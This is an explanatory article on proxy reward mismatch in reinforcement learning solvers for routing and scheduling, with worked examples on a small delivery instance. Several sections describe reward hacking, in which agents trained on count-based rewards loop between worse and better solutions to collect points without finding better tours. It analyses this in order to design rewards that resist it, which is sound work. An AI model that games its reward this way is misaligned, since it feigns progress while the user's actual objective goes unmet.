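# Proxy reward mismatch in reinforcement learning for combinatorial optimisation

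## How a learning agent solves a combinatorial problem

Combinatorial optimisation is the search for the best member of a finite but usually very large set, such as the shortest route for a delivery van, the quickest order for jobs on a group of machines, or the division of a network that cuts the fewest links. Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent receives a number, called the reward, after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers use reinforcement learning to build solvers for combinatorial problems or to guide existing ones.

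The agent learns to maximise the sum of its rewards, but the user cares about the quality of the best solution found. The designer therefore has to choose rewards whose sum is a fair substitute for that quality. Proxy reward mismatch occurs when the substitute is poor, so that training can increase the sum while the solutions get no better, or get worse.

### A delivery round with four customers

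A van leaves a depot, calls on four customers and drives home. The distances are these:

| | Depot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Customer 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Customer 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Customer 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Customer 4 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

The numbers, which can stand for kilometres, come from the output of *TSP_BRUTE* (2013), a program that solves small routing problems by trying every order of visits.

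The table is an instance, meaning one specific problem, and its size is four, the number of customers. A solution is an order of visits. Its cost, written f, is the length of the tour, and the aim is to minimise f. Visiting the customers in numerical order gives f = 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7 = 25. There are twelve different tours, counting a tour and its reverse as one because they have the same length. Their costs range from 19 to 29, with an average of 24. A solution's gap is the percentage by which its cost exceeds the best known or optimal cost. The optimum here is 19, so a tour of length 21 has a gap of about 10.5%.

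A travelling salesman problem with only twenty customers has about 1.2 × 10^18 possible tours. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi pointed out in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (1983) that every exact method then known for the problem needed effort that grew exponentially with the number of stops. Practitioners often settle for heuristics, which find good solutions without guaranteeing the best one.

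Many heuristics start with a complete solution and repeatedly change it. An operator is a rule for making such a change, such as swapping two customers in the van's order. An acceptance rule then determines whether the changed solution replaces the current one. The obvious rule is to accept only shorter tours, but the search can then get stuck. Suppose the van's order is 1-4-2-3, a tour of 21 km. The six possible swaps give tours of 21, 21, 23, 23, 23 and 29 km. None is shorter, so the search stops 2 km above the optimum. It could reach the optimum by first accepting a longer tour, for example by swapping customers 2 and 4 (23 km) and then customers 1 and 2 (19 km).

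Simulated annealing is an acceptance rule that permits such detours. In the form described in *Simulated Annealing* (Nikolaev and Jacobson, 2010), it always accepts a solution that is no worse than the current one, and accepts one that is worse by d with probability exp(−d/T). The temperature T is a positive number that falls towards zero during the run. At T = 2, the rule accepts a step from 21 to 23 with probability exp(−1), or 37%, and a jump from 21 to 29 with probability 2%. At T = 0.5, the probability of accepting the smaller step also falls to 2%.

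A search that can accept worse solutions along the way can easily end on one that is worse than the best it visited. In *Simulated Annealing*, Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis (1992) advise recording the best solution found so far and its cost, because the user cares whether the run ever visited an optimal solution and much less about where it ended. A run therefore has two costs that are easy to confuse. The best-so-far cost is the cost of the best solution found at any point, which is the one the user keeps. The final cost is the cost of the solution held at the last step.

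### The search as a decision process

To train an agent on this search, researchers describe it as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent observes a state, which should include everything that affects what happens next. For the van, this is the current tour, the best cost so far, the temperature and the number of steps left. The agent picks an action, such as swapping customers 2 and 4. The solver tries the swap, applies the acceptance rule, and returns a new state and a reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and is usually computed by a neural network. The horizon is the number of steps in a run.

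The return is the sum of the rewards over the run. Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization*, a survey, give the general form, which includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When the discount factor γ is 1, every reward counts in full, but when γ is 0.5, a reward counts for less than a thousandth as much as an equal reward ten steps earlier. Kallestad (2021) used γ = 0.5 for runs of a thousand steps or more in *Developing an Intelligent Hyperheuristic for Combinatorial Optimization Problems using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, although this value may seem far too low for such a long search.

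Training then adjusts the policy to raise the expected return over many instances. In the textbook version, the undiscounted sum of rewards equals the negative of the cost, so raising the return lowers the cost. *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2025) adopts this version for its software library. It also gives the main reason for using reinforcement learning here, which is that it does not need training instances with known optimal solutions.

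What counts as an action depends on the agent's role. An agent can build a solution piece by piece, starting at the depot and picking the next customer until none remain, so the horizon is roughly the number of customers. A simple rule that needs no training is to drive to the nearest unserved customer. On the van's instance, this rule gives the route 3-2-1-4 and a total of 21 km, because the short early legs leave a 7 km drive home from customer 4. A trained agent is supposed to account for the drive home when it picks earlier customers.

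Alternatively, the agent can change a complete solution, for instance by choosing which two customers to swap. *RL4CO* calls this an improvement policy, and *Learning Memory-Enhanced Improvement Heuristics for Flexible Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) is a recent example from factory scheduling. For an improvement policy, the computing budget determines the horizon.

The agent can also leave the changes to an existing solver and choose only which operator the solver applies next, or set a parameter such as the temperature. A method that chooses operators is called a hyperheuristic. Kallestad gave his agent 29 operators to choose from. Seven ways of removing customers (from a handful at random to 40 at once) combine with four ways of putting them back to make 28, and the last operator relocates the single customer whose move helps most. The agent's state consists of twelve features of the search,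 including the current cost, the best cost so far, the temperature and the number of steps since the last improvement. Because the state doesn't include a map, the same design works for both routing and scheduling. *Policy-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning Hyperheuristics for Job-Shop Scheduling Problems* (2026) takes a similar approach.

The roles overlap. Kallestad describes a framework by Chen and Tian in which one agent picks a part of the solution and another picks the operator to apply to it.

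### Why the reward comes step by step

A reward given once, at the end of the run, and equal to minus the cost of the best solution found would match the objective exactly. Some designers use a reward of this kind. In the travelling salesman formulation that Darvariu and colleagues use as their running example, the agent receives 0 after every choice except the last, and then the negative of the tour length. They report that many of the works they survey reward only the finished solution, partly because this avoids computing the cost at intermediate steps. They also note that this makes the signal sparse and credit hard to assign.

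Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions contributed to a good result. Policy gradient methods, a common family of training methods, handle it crudely. The agent runs its policy, the training program adds up the reward to get the return, and every action in a high-return run becomes more likely. In the basic version, each action is weighted by the whole return. If a run of 1,000 swaps ends well, the swap that found the good tour and the 600th swap, which did nothing, get equal credit. The effects of useless swaps cancel out when averaged over enough runs, but this can take a very large number of runs when a single return is used to judge a thousand decisions.

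Discounting does not solve the problem of giving a reward only at the end. With γ = 0.5 and 1,000 steps, the final reward is multiplied by about 2 × 10^−301 when it is credited to the first action. The first several hundred actions would then receive practically no reward, whatever the agent chose.

An experiment by Kallestad is relevant here, although his reward was not given only at the end. He trained one set of agents on a reward tied to the cost of the best solution found, and another on a count reward, which gives fixed points for an improving or accepted step regardless of the size of the improvement. He took the points from adaptive large neighbourhood search, an older solver that favours operators with recent successes. The test problem was pickup and delivery with time windows, in five sizes. In runs of 1,000 steps, the agents trained on the best cost had the lower average gap at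 all five sizes, with 4.39% against 4.85% on the instances with 80 pickup-and-delivery requests. In runs of 10,000 steps, the agents trained on the count reward had the lower average gap at every size, with 2.95% against 3.87% on the same instances.

Kallestad's explanation is that a good choice of operator often improves the solution only some steps later, and that improvements become rarer in long runs, so the reward signal arrives later and is noisier. He adds that the long-run agents may have needed more training than he had time for. Either way, the reward closer to what the user wants produced worse solutions when the horizon was long, which is a fairly strong argument for step-by-step rewards.

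### Six steps of the example

The van's instance is small enough to follow such points by hand. Let the agent choose which two customers to swap, let simulated annealing accept or reject the result at a fixed temperature of 2, and use the simplest count reward: 1 point if the step lowers the current cost, 0 otherwise. There is no discounting. One possible run looks like this:

| Step | Customers swapped | Order after the step | Current cost | Best-so-far cost | Reward | Return so far |
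|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1-2-3-4 | 25 | 25 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 1-2-4-3 | 23 | 23 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 1-4-2-3 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 4 (cost 29, rejected) | 1-4-2-3 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 1-2-4-3 | 23 | 21 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 and 2 | 2-1-4-3 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 2 and 4 | 4-1-2-3 | 21 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

In the last row, the solver ends on a tour of length 21, the user receives a tour of length 19, the final step has a reward of 0, and the agent has learned from a return of 3. Step 4 made the optimum reachable but received a reward of 0.

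In a second run, the agent takes the same first two steps, then spends the remaining four swapping customers 2 and 4 back and forth. The cost goes 23, 21, 23, 21. If the acceptance rule accepts the worse tour both times, the rewards for these steps are 0, 1, 0, 1, and the return for all six steps is 4. The best-so-far cost stays at 21. This run has the higher return, but it gives the user a tour 2 km longer. With a discount factor of 0.5, its return is still higher, at about 1.66 compared with 1.56 for the run that finds the optimum.

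### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the usual definitions: designers rely on proxy rewards that approximate the true objective, and reward hacking occurs when an agent earns high proxy returns but achieves poor true outcomes. Most writing on reward hacking concerns objectives that nobody can specify properly. In combinatorial problems, however, the objective f is normally stated explicitly, and a computer can evaluate it. Designers use a proxy because f is hard to learn from or, for some problems, slow to compute.

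A proxy reward is a reward that designers use in place of the fall in cost, although its return does not equal that fall. Reward hacking is gaining proxy return in ways that lower performance on the true objective. In the formal definition by Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), which the same paper recounts, performance is lower when the agent trained on the proxy does worse on the true objective than a reference policy. Using a proxy is not hacking in itself. Kallestad's count reward is a proxy, and his long-run agents did better with it. His thesis also names reward hacking as something a good reward function has to prevent.

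Two other failures also end in bad solutions, and people can mistake either for hacking.

Unstable training is one cause of poor solutions. The return fluctuates or never rises, and the agent learns little. Kallestad's 10,000-step agents trained on the best cost seem to be an example. By his account, they failed to learn effectively from a reward that roughly matched the objective, though someone who saw only their gaps might blame the reward.

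An agent can also transfer poorly, doing well on the instances it trained on, by both return and cost, but badly on new ones. Darvariu and colleagues describe an agent that adds links to a network to make it more robust. When trained for resilience to random failures, the agent also performed well on larger networks. Its performance on them collapsed when the training objective was resilience to targeted attacks, which is closely related, and such a collapse can happen without a faulty reward.

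Hacking has a different pattern: on the same instances, over the same stretch of training, the return goes up and so does the cost.

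## When the return and the cost must agree

Some rewards make that pattern impossible because a higher return arithmetically implies a lower cost. These rewards provide a standard for judging the others.

### What an unhackable proxy would be

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a proxy reward is hackable. Given a true reward function and a set of policies, a proxy is hackable if the set contains two policies, P and Q, such that Q has the higher expected proxy return but P has the higher expected true return. Training that moved an agent from P to Q would appear to improve the agent while making it worse under the true reward. If the set contains no such policies, the proxy is unhackable, so raising its expected return within the set can never lower the expected true return.

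Skalse and colleagues considered the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random. They proved that, unless every policy is equally good, a proxy is unhackable over this set in only two cases: either all policies have the same expected proxy return, so the agent has nothing to learn from, or the proxy ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward.

The van's instance shows why the condition is so strict. Suppose the true return of a run is the fall in cost from the 25 km starting tour, and a designer uses the square of that fall as a proxy. The proxy ranks any two runs correctly, but it can still rank policies wrongly, because a policy's return is an average over runs. One policy always finds the 21 km tour, for a true return of 4 and a proxy return of 16. Another finds the 19 km optimum half the time and otherwise keeps the starting tour. Its true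 return is 6 or 0, which averages 3, and its proxy return is 36 or 0, which averages 18. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the expected proxy return from 16 to 18 but lengthens the average tour from 21 to 22 km.

Training works on averages, so a proxy must do more than rank individual runs correctly. In effect, the expected proxy return must equal the expected true return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. Skalse and colleagues also proved that limiting the comparison to policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not relax this requirement. A neural network policy normally gives every available action some probability, so the result applies to most of the agents discussed here.

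For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones, there are always useful proxies that are unhackable without matching the true ranking, but it is easy to choose a hackable one instead. In an example by Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

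By this standard, nearly every proxy a designer might use in a solver is hackable. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to hacking in five out of nine settings. Training passes through only some of the possible policies and may never reach a harmful one. Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to limit either the policies or the amount of optimisation. A stopping rule from work on Goodhart's law limits the amount of optimisation.

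A proxy's errors can even help the agent learn. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analysed policy gradient training in a simplified, single-decision setting. They proved that training can stall for an arbitrarily long time around mediocre outputs if the agent already produces them often. A proxy that scores those outputs too low can steer the agent away from them, making the true return rise faster than it would under the true reward. They apply the result to language models, but a routing agent that keeps finding decent tours could presumably stall in the same way. A reward that passes the test of Skalse and colleagues therefore protects against one kind of failure, but it is not necessarily the best reward to learn from.

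### Rewards that add up to the fall in cost

The improvement reward is the fall in cost at each step. Let s₀ be the starting solution, sₜ the solution held after t steps, and n the horizon. The reward for the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁ is f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁), and without discounting the return is

[f(s₀) − f(s₁)] + [f(s₁) − f(s₂)] + … + [f(sₙ₋₁) − f(sₙ)] = f(s₀) − f(sₙ)

Every cost between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so these costs cancel, which makes this a telescoping sum. Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, uses the same sum for an agent that edits topological summaries of data, and notes that it requires a fixed starting cost. An agent that could choose its starting solution could raise its return by picking a high-cost one.

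The return contains the final cost, though, and the user keeps the best-so-far cost. Under simulated annealing the two can differ, so the reward needs a small change. Let bₜ be the lowest cost reached in the first t steps, counting the start. The best-so-far reward is

max(0, bₜ − f(sₜ₊₁))

The agent is rewarded only when it finds a solution that costs less than the best so far, and the reward is the reduction in cost. This reward equals bₜ − bₜ₊₁, where bₜ is the lowest cost found by step t. The sum therefore telescopes again, and the return is f(s₀) − bₙ, the starting cost minus the lowest cost found.

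The two six-step runs on the van's instance show the difference. The detour run reaches the 19 km optimum, while the back-and-forth run alternates between 21 and 23 km.

| Undiscounted return | Detour run | Back-and-forth run |
|---|---|---|
| Count reward | 3 | 4 |
| Improvement reward | 4 | 4 |
| Best-so-far reward | 6 | 4 |
| Length of the tour the user keeps | 19 km | 21 km |

The count reward favours the run whose best tour is longer. The improvement reward scores the two runs equally, because both start at 25 km and end at 21 km. Only the best-so-far reward favours the run that found the shorter tour.

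The formula needs to compare the new solution with the record. If a designer instead used max(0, f(sₜ) − f(sₜ₊₁)), which ignores steps that make the current solution worse, the back-and-forth agent would earn 2 on every return from 23 to 21 km, for as long as the run lasts. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, derive the general formula for bonuses of this form and show that an agent going around a loop earns half of the total rise and fall in f. They also tried such a bonus on agents that had to cross a small grid to a goal, and none learned the task in 20 runs.

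### Why the agent must know the record

The best-so-far reward depends on the record bₜ, which the agent cannot infer from the current solution alone. An agent that moves from the 23 km tour to the 21 km tour earns 2 if its record is 23 km and 0 if its record is 21 km. If the state leaves out the record, the same state and action can therefore lead to different rewards.

The best action can change too. *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) gives an example in which the agent's score is the largest single reward it collects. The agent first collects 6, then chooses between a gamble that pays 12 or 0 with equal chances and a safer option that pays 9 or 7 with equal chances. Its score stays at 6 if the gamble pays 0, so the gamble is worth (12 + 6)/2 = 9 and the safer option 8. Without the earlier 6, the gamble is worth 6 and the safer option still 8. Similarly, a solver risks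 little by destroying half of a good solution if it has already saved a copy.

*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows that the best-so-far reward is one case of a general method. The objective can be any function G of the whole sequence of rewards, such as the largest reward, the smallest, or the average divided by the standard deviation (the Sharpe ratio used in finance). The method replaces each reward with the change it causes in G, so the new rewards sum to G. It also adds to the state whatever the solver needs to calculate that change.

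They prove that the expected sum of the new rewards equals the expected value of G for any policy, including half-trained ones, even when the environment is random. Ordinary training methods therefore work without modification. In the worst case the state has to store the entire history of rewards, but a few numbers were enough for every objective they considered.

For the best-so-far cost, the only extra number needed is the gap between the current cost and the record. At step 5 of the detour run, the agent has a 23 km tour and its record is 21 km, so the gap is 2 km. The step shortens the tour by 4 km. The first 2 km only bring it back to the record, so the reward is 4 − 2 = 2, and the gap drops to 0.

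Nägele and colleagues also tested a two-step problem where the objective is the smaller of two rewards and the best second action depends on the first reward. Their method, which adds the past reward to the state, found the optimal policy, with an expected score of −0.15. An earlier method that does not add it reached only −0.5.

When the state includes the lowest cost found so far, the best-so-far reward satisfies the strict condition of Skalse and colleagues. Its expected return is the expected starting cost minus the expected lowest cost, and the agent cannot influence the starting cost. The reward therefore ranks all policies in the same order as a user who cares about the average lowest cost.

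### Does the matching reward train better agents?

Nägele and colleagues compared this reward with the improvement reward on problems where an agent repeatedly changes a solution to lower its cost. They expected this reward to help for three reasons. The agent doesn't have to learn when to stop, the training signal should be less noisy because it ignores everything after the best solution, and the agent isn't penalised for passing through worse solutions on its way out of a local optimum.

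Their simplest test was a toy problem with runs of ten steps. At each step the agent could move left, move right or stay, and it had to climb over a peak in the cost to reach the lowest point. The agents trained on the best-so-far reward learned much faster. To find out why, the researchers paused training at intervals and ran 1,000 trajectories with the policy frozen. Early in training, the best-so-far reward gave less noisy estimates of how to adjust the policy. The average adjustment also pointed in a somewhat different direction, so lower noise was only part of the explanation.

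The second problem was simplifying ZX-diagrams, which are graphs that represent quantum processes. The cost is the number of nodes, the agent has six actions for every node and six for every edge, and a run lasts 20 steps. Agents trained on the best-so-far reward ended up at about the same level as those trained on the improvement reward, but got there in about half as many training steps. Their policies also stayed more random during training, which Nägele and colleagues take as a sign of better exploration.

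The results from quantum error correction were mixed. The agent adds elementary operations to a quantum program until the program performs its task, so the right stopping point is known in advance and one of the three expected advantages disappears. The researchers averaged performance over all of training and divided the score for the best-so-far reward by the score for the improvement reward. On five tasks of discovering new error-correcting codes, the ratio was within 0.3% of 1. On five tasks of preparing a particular quantum state, the ratio for the average of ten agents ranged from 1.03 to 1.62.

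All of this supports the best-so-far reward for short runs. Nägele and colleagues report that learning started slowly when runs lasted many hundreds of steps. They suggest that an untrained agent mostly makes the solution worse, so it receives zero reward for almost the entire run. They propose starting with short runs and lengthening them during training, but didn't test this.

In the van's instance, all costs are whole numbers between 19 and 29 km, so a run that starts at 25 km can contain at most six steps with a positive best-so-far reward, however long it is. A count reward can be positive on hundreds of steps in a run of 1,000. This fits Kallestad's finding that the count reward did better only in the longer runs.

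Veviurko and colleagues also optimise the best-so-far objective, but they change the training algorithm instead of the rewards. Their agent maximises the largest reward in the run rather than the sum. If the reward at each step measures the quality of the current solution, the largest reward is the one for the best solution found. Nägele and colleagues describe this method and their own as effectively equivalent for this objective, although their own needs no changes to the training software.

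The experiments by Veviurko and colleagues involve reaching goals, so they are only indirect evidence about routing or scheduling. In one, an agent steers a ball through a maze for 1,000 steps and can collect smaller rewards along the way. The researchers varied the spacing between these smaller rewards. Agents that maximised the largest reward learned to reach the goal at every spacing, but when the smaller rewards were far apart, standard agents tended to stay at one of them. An agent that maximises the largest reward gains nothing by staying, because it keeps credit for the reward after it leaves. A solver at a local optimum is in much the same position as an agent at one of the smaller rewards.

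These maze runs were 1,000 steps long, so a long horizon does not always make this kind of objective fail. The spacing of the rewards probably matters more than the number of steps.

### What discounting changes

The telescoping argument needs every reward to count in full. Suppose two runs start from the same solution. Run A lowers the cost by 10 at the first step and by 30 at the tenth. Run B lowers it by 20 at the first step and never again. Run A ends with a cost 20 lower than run B. With a discount factor of 0.5, the returns are

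run A: 10 + 0.5⁹ × 30 ≈ 10.06

run B: 20

The agent learns to prefer run B. Neither run ever makes the solution worse, so the improvement reward and the best-so-far reward are identical here, and both lead to the wrong choice.

Run A has the higher return only if the discount factor is above about 0.885. If its larger improvement came at step 100 instead of step 10, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.989. With the common choice of 0.99, run B has the higher return if run A's larger improvement comes after step 110.

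With the improvement reward, the agent minimises a weighted average of the costs after each step, because the discounted return can be rearranged as f(s₀) minus that average. The cost after step t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, except that the final cost, after step n, has weight γⁿ⁻¹. The weights add up to 1. With γ = 0.5, half the weight falls on the cost after the first step and a quarter on the cost after the second. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the first 100 steps have 63% of the weight, and the final cost has about 0.004%. The same holds for the best-so-far reward, with the best cost so far in place of the current cost.

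A discounted agent is therefore learning to find good solutions early. Some users want this, for example because they may have to interrupt the solver at any moment, but a user who will wait for all 1,000 steps does not.

Discounting also makes detours less attractive under the improvement reward. Going from 21 km up to 23 km and then down to 19 km gives rewards of −2 and then 4. With γ = 0.5, the return is −2 + 0.5 × 4 = 0, the same as doing nothing, and with any lower γ the detour is worse than doing nothing. Under the best-so-far reward, the same detour returns 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1, so it is still better than doing nothing.

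Kallestad's agents used a discount factor of γ = 0.5, which removes most of the connection between a reward tied to the best cost and the outcome of a 10,000-step run. This may partly explain why his long-run agents did poorly with that reward.

Veviurko and colleagues' method has a similar problem because it discounts the rewards before taking the largest. With γ = 0.99, a solution found 100 steps later needs a reward about 2.7 times as large to count as an improvement.

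The obvious fix is to set γ to 1, which is possible because runs have a fixed length. However, the return then includes the noise from every later step, which is one reason designers discount rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

Another way to guide an agent step by step is reward shaping, which adds a bonus to the true reward. A poorly chosen bonus can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016) describes an example from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, rewarding it for riding towards the goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles near the starting point.

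Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that gives every state a number, usually higher for more promising states. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size, so cycling between states gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. They also proved that no other form of bonus can guarantee this unless the designer knows something about the environment's dynamics and rewards.

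The guarantee depends on how runs end. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the original proof covers processes that go on for ever or finish in an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave. Solvers usually stop after a fixed number of steps, on whatever solution they happen to hold. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens then. The bonuses telescope, and the return of a run with n steps becomes

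shaped return = original return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), but its actions affect which state the run ends in, so γⁿΦ(sₙ) can change which policy is best. Grześ gives an example with two possible end states, one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the other with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. For any discount factor above 10/99, the shaped agent prefers the state with no reward. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to zero in whichever state the run ends.

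### Shaping with no reward underneath

In combinatorial problems, the natural potential is minus the cost, Φ = −f. Without discounting, the bonus is then f(s) − f(s′), which is the improvement reward. The theorem does not guarantee that this reward is aligned with the cost if the base reward, to which the designer adds the bonus, is zero. This is often the case, because the problem has no other reward. A study of learned local search uses a shaping argument of this kind to connect the improvement reward to the cost.

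Under the theorem, adding the bonus does not change which policies are optimal. This guarantee is not useful when the base reward is zero, because every policy then earns zero and is optimal, including one that makes solutions worse. Every policy therefore remains optimal after shaping.

On the van's instance, following the rule for end states sets the final potential to zero, so the bonus for the last step becomes the full cost of the tour held just before it. The six bonuses are 2, 2, 0, −2, 4 and 19 in the detour run, and 2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and 23 in the back-and-forth run. Both add up to 25, the starting cost. Every possible run has this same return, so maximising the return does not favour any of them.

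The improvement reward works because it keeps the final potential, Φ(sₙ) = −f(sₙ), which Grześ's rule removes to protect the original task. The return is then f(s₀) − f(sₙ), and the final potential is the only term that contains the final cost. The alignment comes from this telescoping sum, so a designer has to check the sum directly, including how the run ends and whether the agent discounts.

A sound version of the shaping argument starts from a nonzero base reward that matches the objective exactly. This reward is minus the lowest cost, −bₙ, at the last step and zero before it. The shaping bonus uses the potential Φ = −bₜ, set to zero at the end, with no discounting. The reward at every step before the last is then bₜ − bₜ₊₁. At the last step, the bonus is bₙ₋₁ and the base reward is −bₙ, which add up to bₙ₋₁ − bₙ. The total is therefore the best-so-far reward at every step, and by the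 theorem, spreading the final reward over the run in this way does not change which policies are best.

With discounting, the potential form has an advantage over the plain improvement reward. If the bonus is f(s) − γf(s′) and the final potential is kept, the discounted return is f(s₀) − γⁿf(sₙ), so in runs of equal length, a lower final cost always means a higher return. Run A now has a higher return than run B, but with γ = 0.5 and ten steps, a difference of 20 in cost becomes a difference of only about 0.02 in return. With 1,000 steps, the difference would be far too small to learn from.

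If runs can differ in length, the return can even rank tours in the wrong order. With γ = 0.9, stopping at step 5 with the 19 km tour contributes −0.9⁵ × 19 ≈ −11.2 to the return. Stopping at step 20 with the 29 km tour, the longest possible, contributes only about −3.5, so the agent can increase its return by prolonging the run.

The potential form also makes the undiscounted sum of rewards an unreliable measure of progress during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar split the bonus into the actual progress and a per-step term, which for Φ = −f equals (1 − γ)f(s′). This term adds a small reward at every step, and the reward is larger when the solution is worse. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, if one run's cost is one unit higher than another's after every step, its undiscounted sum is 9 units higher. The undiscounted sum could therefore rise during training while solutions get worse, although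 the discounted return is sound.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only which policies are optimal. The choice of potential still affects how quickly an agent finds one. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's experiments, agents had to cross a grid through a single gap in a line of lava. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit and more than doubled the number of deaths in the lava early in training.

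Cost as a potential is closer to straight-line distance, because it ignores detours. The van's 21 km tour is only 2 km longer than the optimum, but the search has to pass through a longer tour to get there. Ng and colleagues pointed out that the best return still achievable from each state is an especially good potential, and it would account for such detours. For a hard combinatorial problem, however, calculating it amounts to solving the problem.

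## Rewards that count improvements

Count rewards give frequent feedback on the same scale for every problem, but the return no longer matches the cost exactly. The agent earns more points for two falls of 1 km than for one fall of 10 km, and it still earns points for a fall that only undoes an earlier rise, as in the van's back-and-forth run.

### Where the points come from

Many count rewards go back to adaptive large neighbourhood search (ALNS), which Ropke and Pisinger introduced in 2006. When a large neighbourhood search changes a tour, a destroy operator removes some customers and a repair operator puts them back, for example by inserting each one where it adds the least distance. Such a step can improve a tour that smaller changes cannot. No swap of two customers improves the van's 21 km tour, 1-4-2-3. But removing customer 2 leaves a 14 km tour of the other three, and putting customer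 2 back at the front adds the least distance, 5 km, which gives the optimal 19 km tour.

ALNS keeps several operators of each kind and adjusts during the run how often it uses them. Johnn, Darvariu and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Operator Selection in the ALNS Metaheuristic*, describe the bookkeeping. The solver divides the run into segments. Within a segment, an operator collects the most points for a step that produces a new best solution, fewer for a lesser improvement, and fewest for a step to a worse solution that passes the acceptance rule. At the end of the segment, the solver updates the weight of each operator that scored:

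new weight = (1 − α) × old weight + α × (points ÷ number of uses)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weights respond to new scores. In the next segment, the probability of choosing an operator is proportional to its weight. Suppose an operator scores 5 for a new best solution, 3 for any other improvement and 1 for an accepted worse solution. If the solver used it 20 times, with 2 new bests, 4 other improvements and 6 accepted worse solutions, it has 28 points, or 1.4 per use. If its weight was 1 and α is 0.2, its new weight is 1.08.

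Giving points for worse solutions makes sense in ALNS, because the search needs some operators that disturb a solution it can't otherwise improve. The scores can also do little harm, because an operator's weight is an average over every situation in which the solver used it, so ALNS can't learn to spoil a solution in order to mend it on the next step. Johnn and colleagues stress that a trained agent's estimates, unlike these weights, depend on the current solution. They also cite Turkeš and colleagues' analysis of 25 ALNS implementations, in which adaptive weights improved the objective by only 0.14% on average.

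### From scores to a reward

Kallestad's hyperheuristic, called DRLH, replaces the weights with a trained agent but keeps the points. Kallestad, Hasibi and colleagues (2023), in *A general deep reinforcement learning hyperheuristic framework for solving combinatorial optimization problems*, later presented it in a journal. In the thesis, the agent's reward for a step is

- 5 if the new solution costs less than the best so far,
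- 3 if it costs less than the current solution but doesn't beat the best,
- 1 if it costs no less than the current solution but the acceptance rule accepts it,
- 0 otherwise.

Kallestad included the one-point reward to encourage the agent to use disruptive operators once it can no longer improve the current solution. He also wanted the agent and ALNS to use the same scores so that the comparison would be fair. But Ropke and Pisinger withheld the two lower scores from solutions that the search had accepted before, and the DRLH formula has no such condition.

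Over six steps, the van's detour run earns 17 points from three new bests, two accepted steps to worse tours and one rejection. The back-and-forth run finds two new bests and then alternates between 21 and 23 km, earning 1, 3, 1 and 3 points, for a total of 18. It therefore scores higher than the detour run, which finds the optimum, despite the extra points for new bests. The order is the same with a discount factor of 0.5, when the detour run earns about 8.0 and the back-and-forth run about 8.3.

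### A loop worth two points a step

The same trick works in a search of any length. The agent earns 1 point for moving to a worse solution that the rule accepts and 3 points for moving back, then repeats the two moves. This loop earns an average of 2 points a step, or 2,000 over 1,000 steps, without changing the best-so-far cost. A run that finds a new best at each of its first 200 steps and then proposes 800 changes that the rule rejects earns only 1,000.

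The agent can earn more than two points a step. One large rise followed by nine small falls earns 1 + 9 × 3 = 28 points in ten steps. The agent can also earn points by leaving the solution unchanged. Simulated annealing always accepts a change of zero, so under the formula as written, an operator that puts every customer back where it was earns 1 point, and a thousand such steps earn as much as the productive run.

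Kallestad's discount factor of 0.5 changes the comparison:

| Behaviour | Return over 1,000 steps, undiscounted | Return with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A new best at every step | 5,000 | 10 |
| 200 new bests, then only rejections | 1,000 | 10 at the start, 0 after the stall |
| The loop, starting with the rise | 2,000 | 3.3 |
| Unchanged solutions | 1,000 | 2 |
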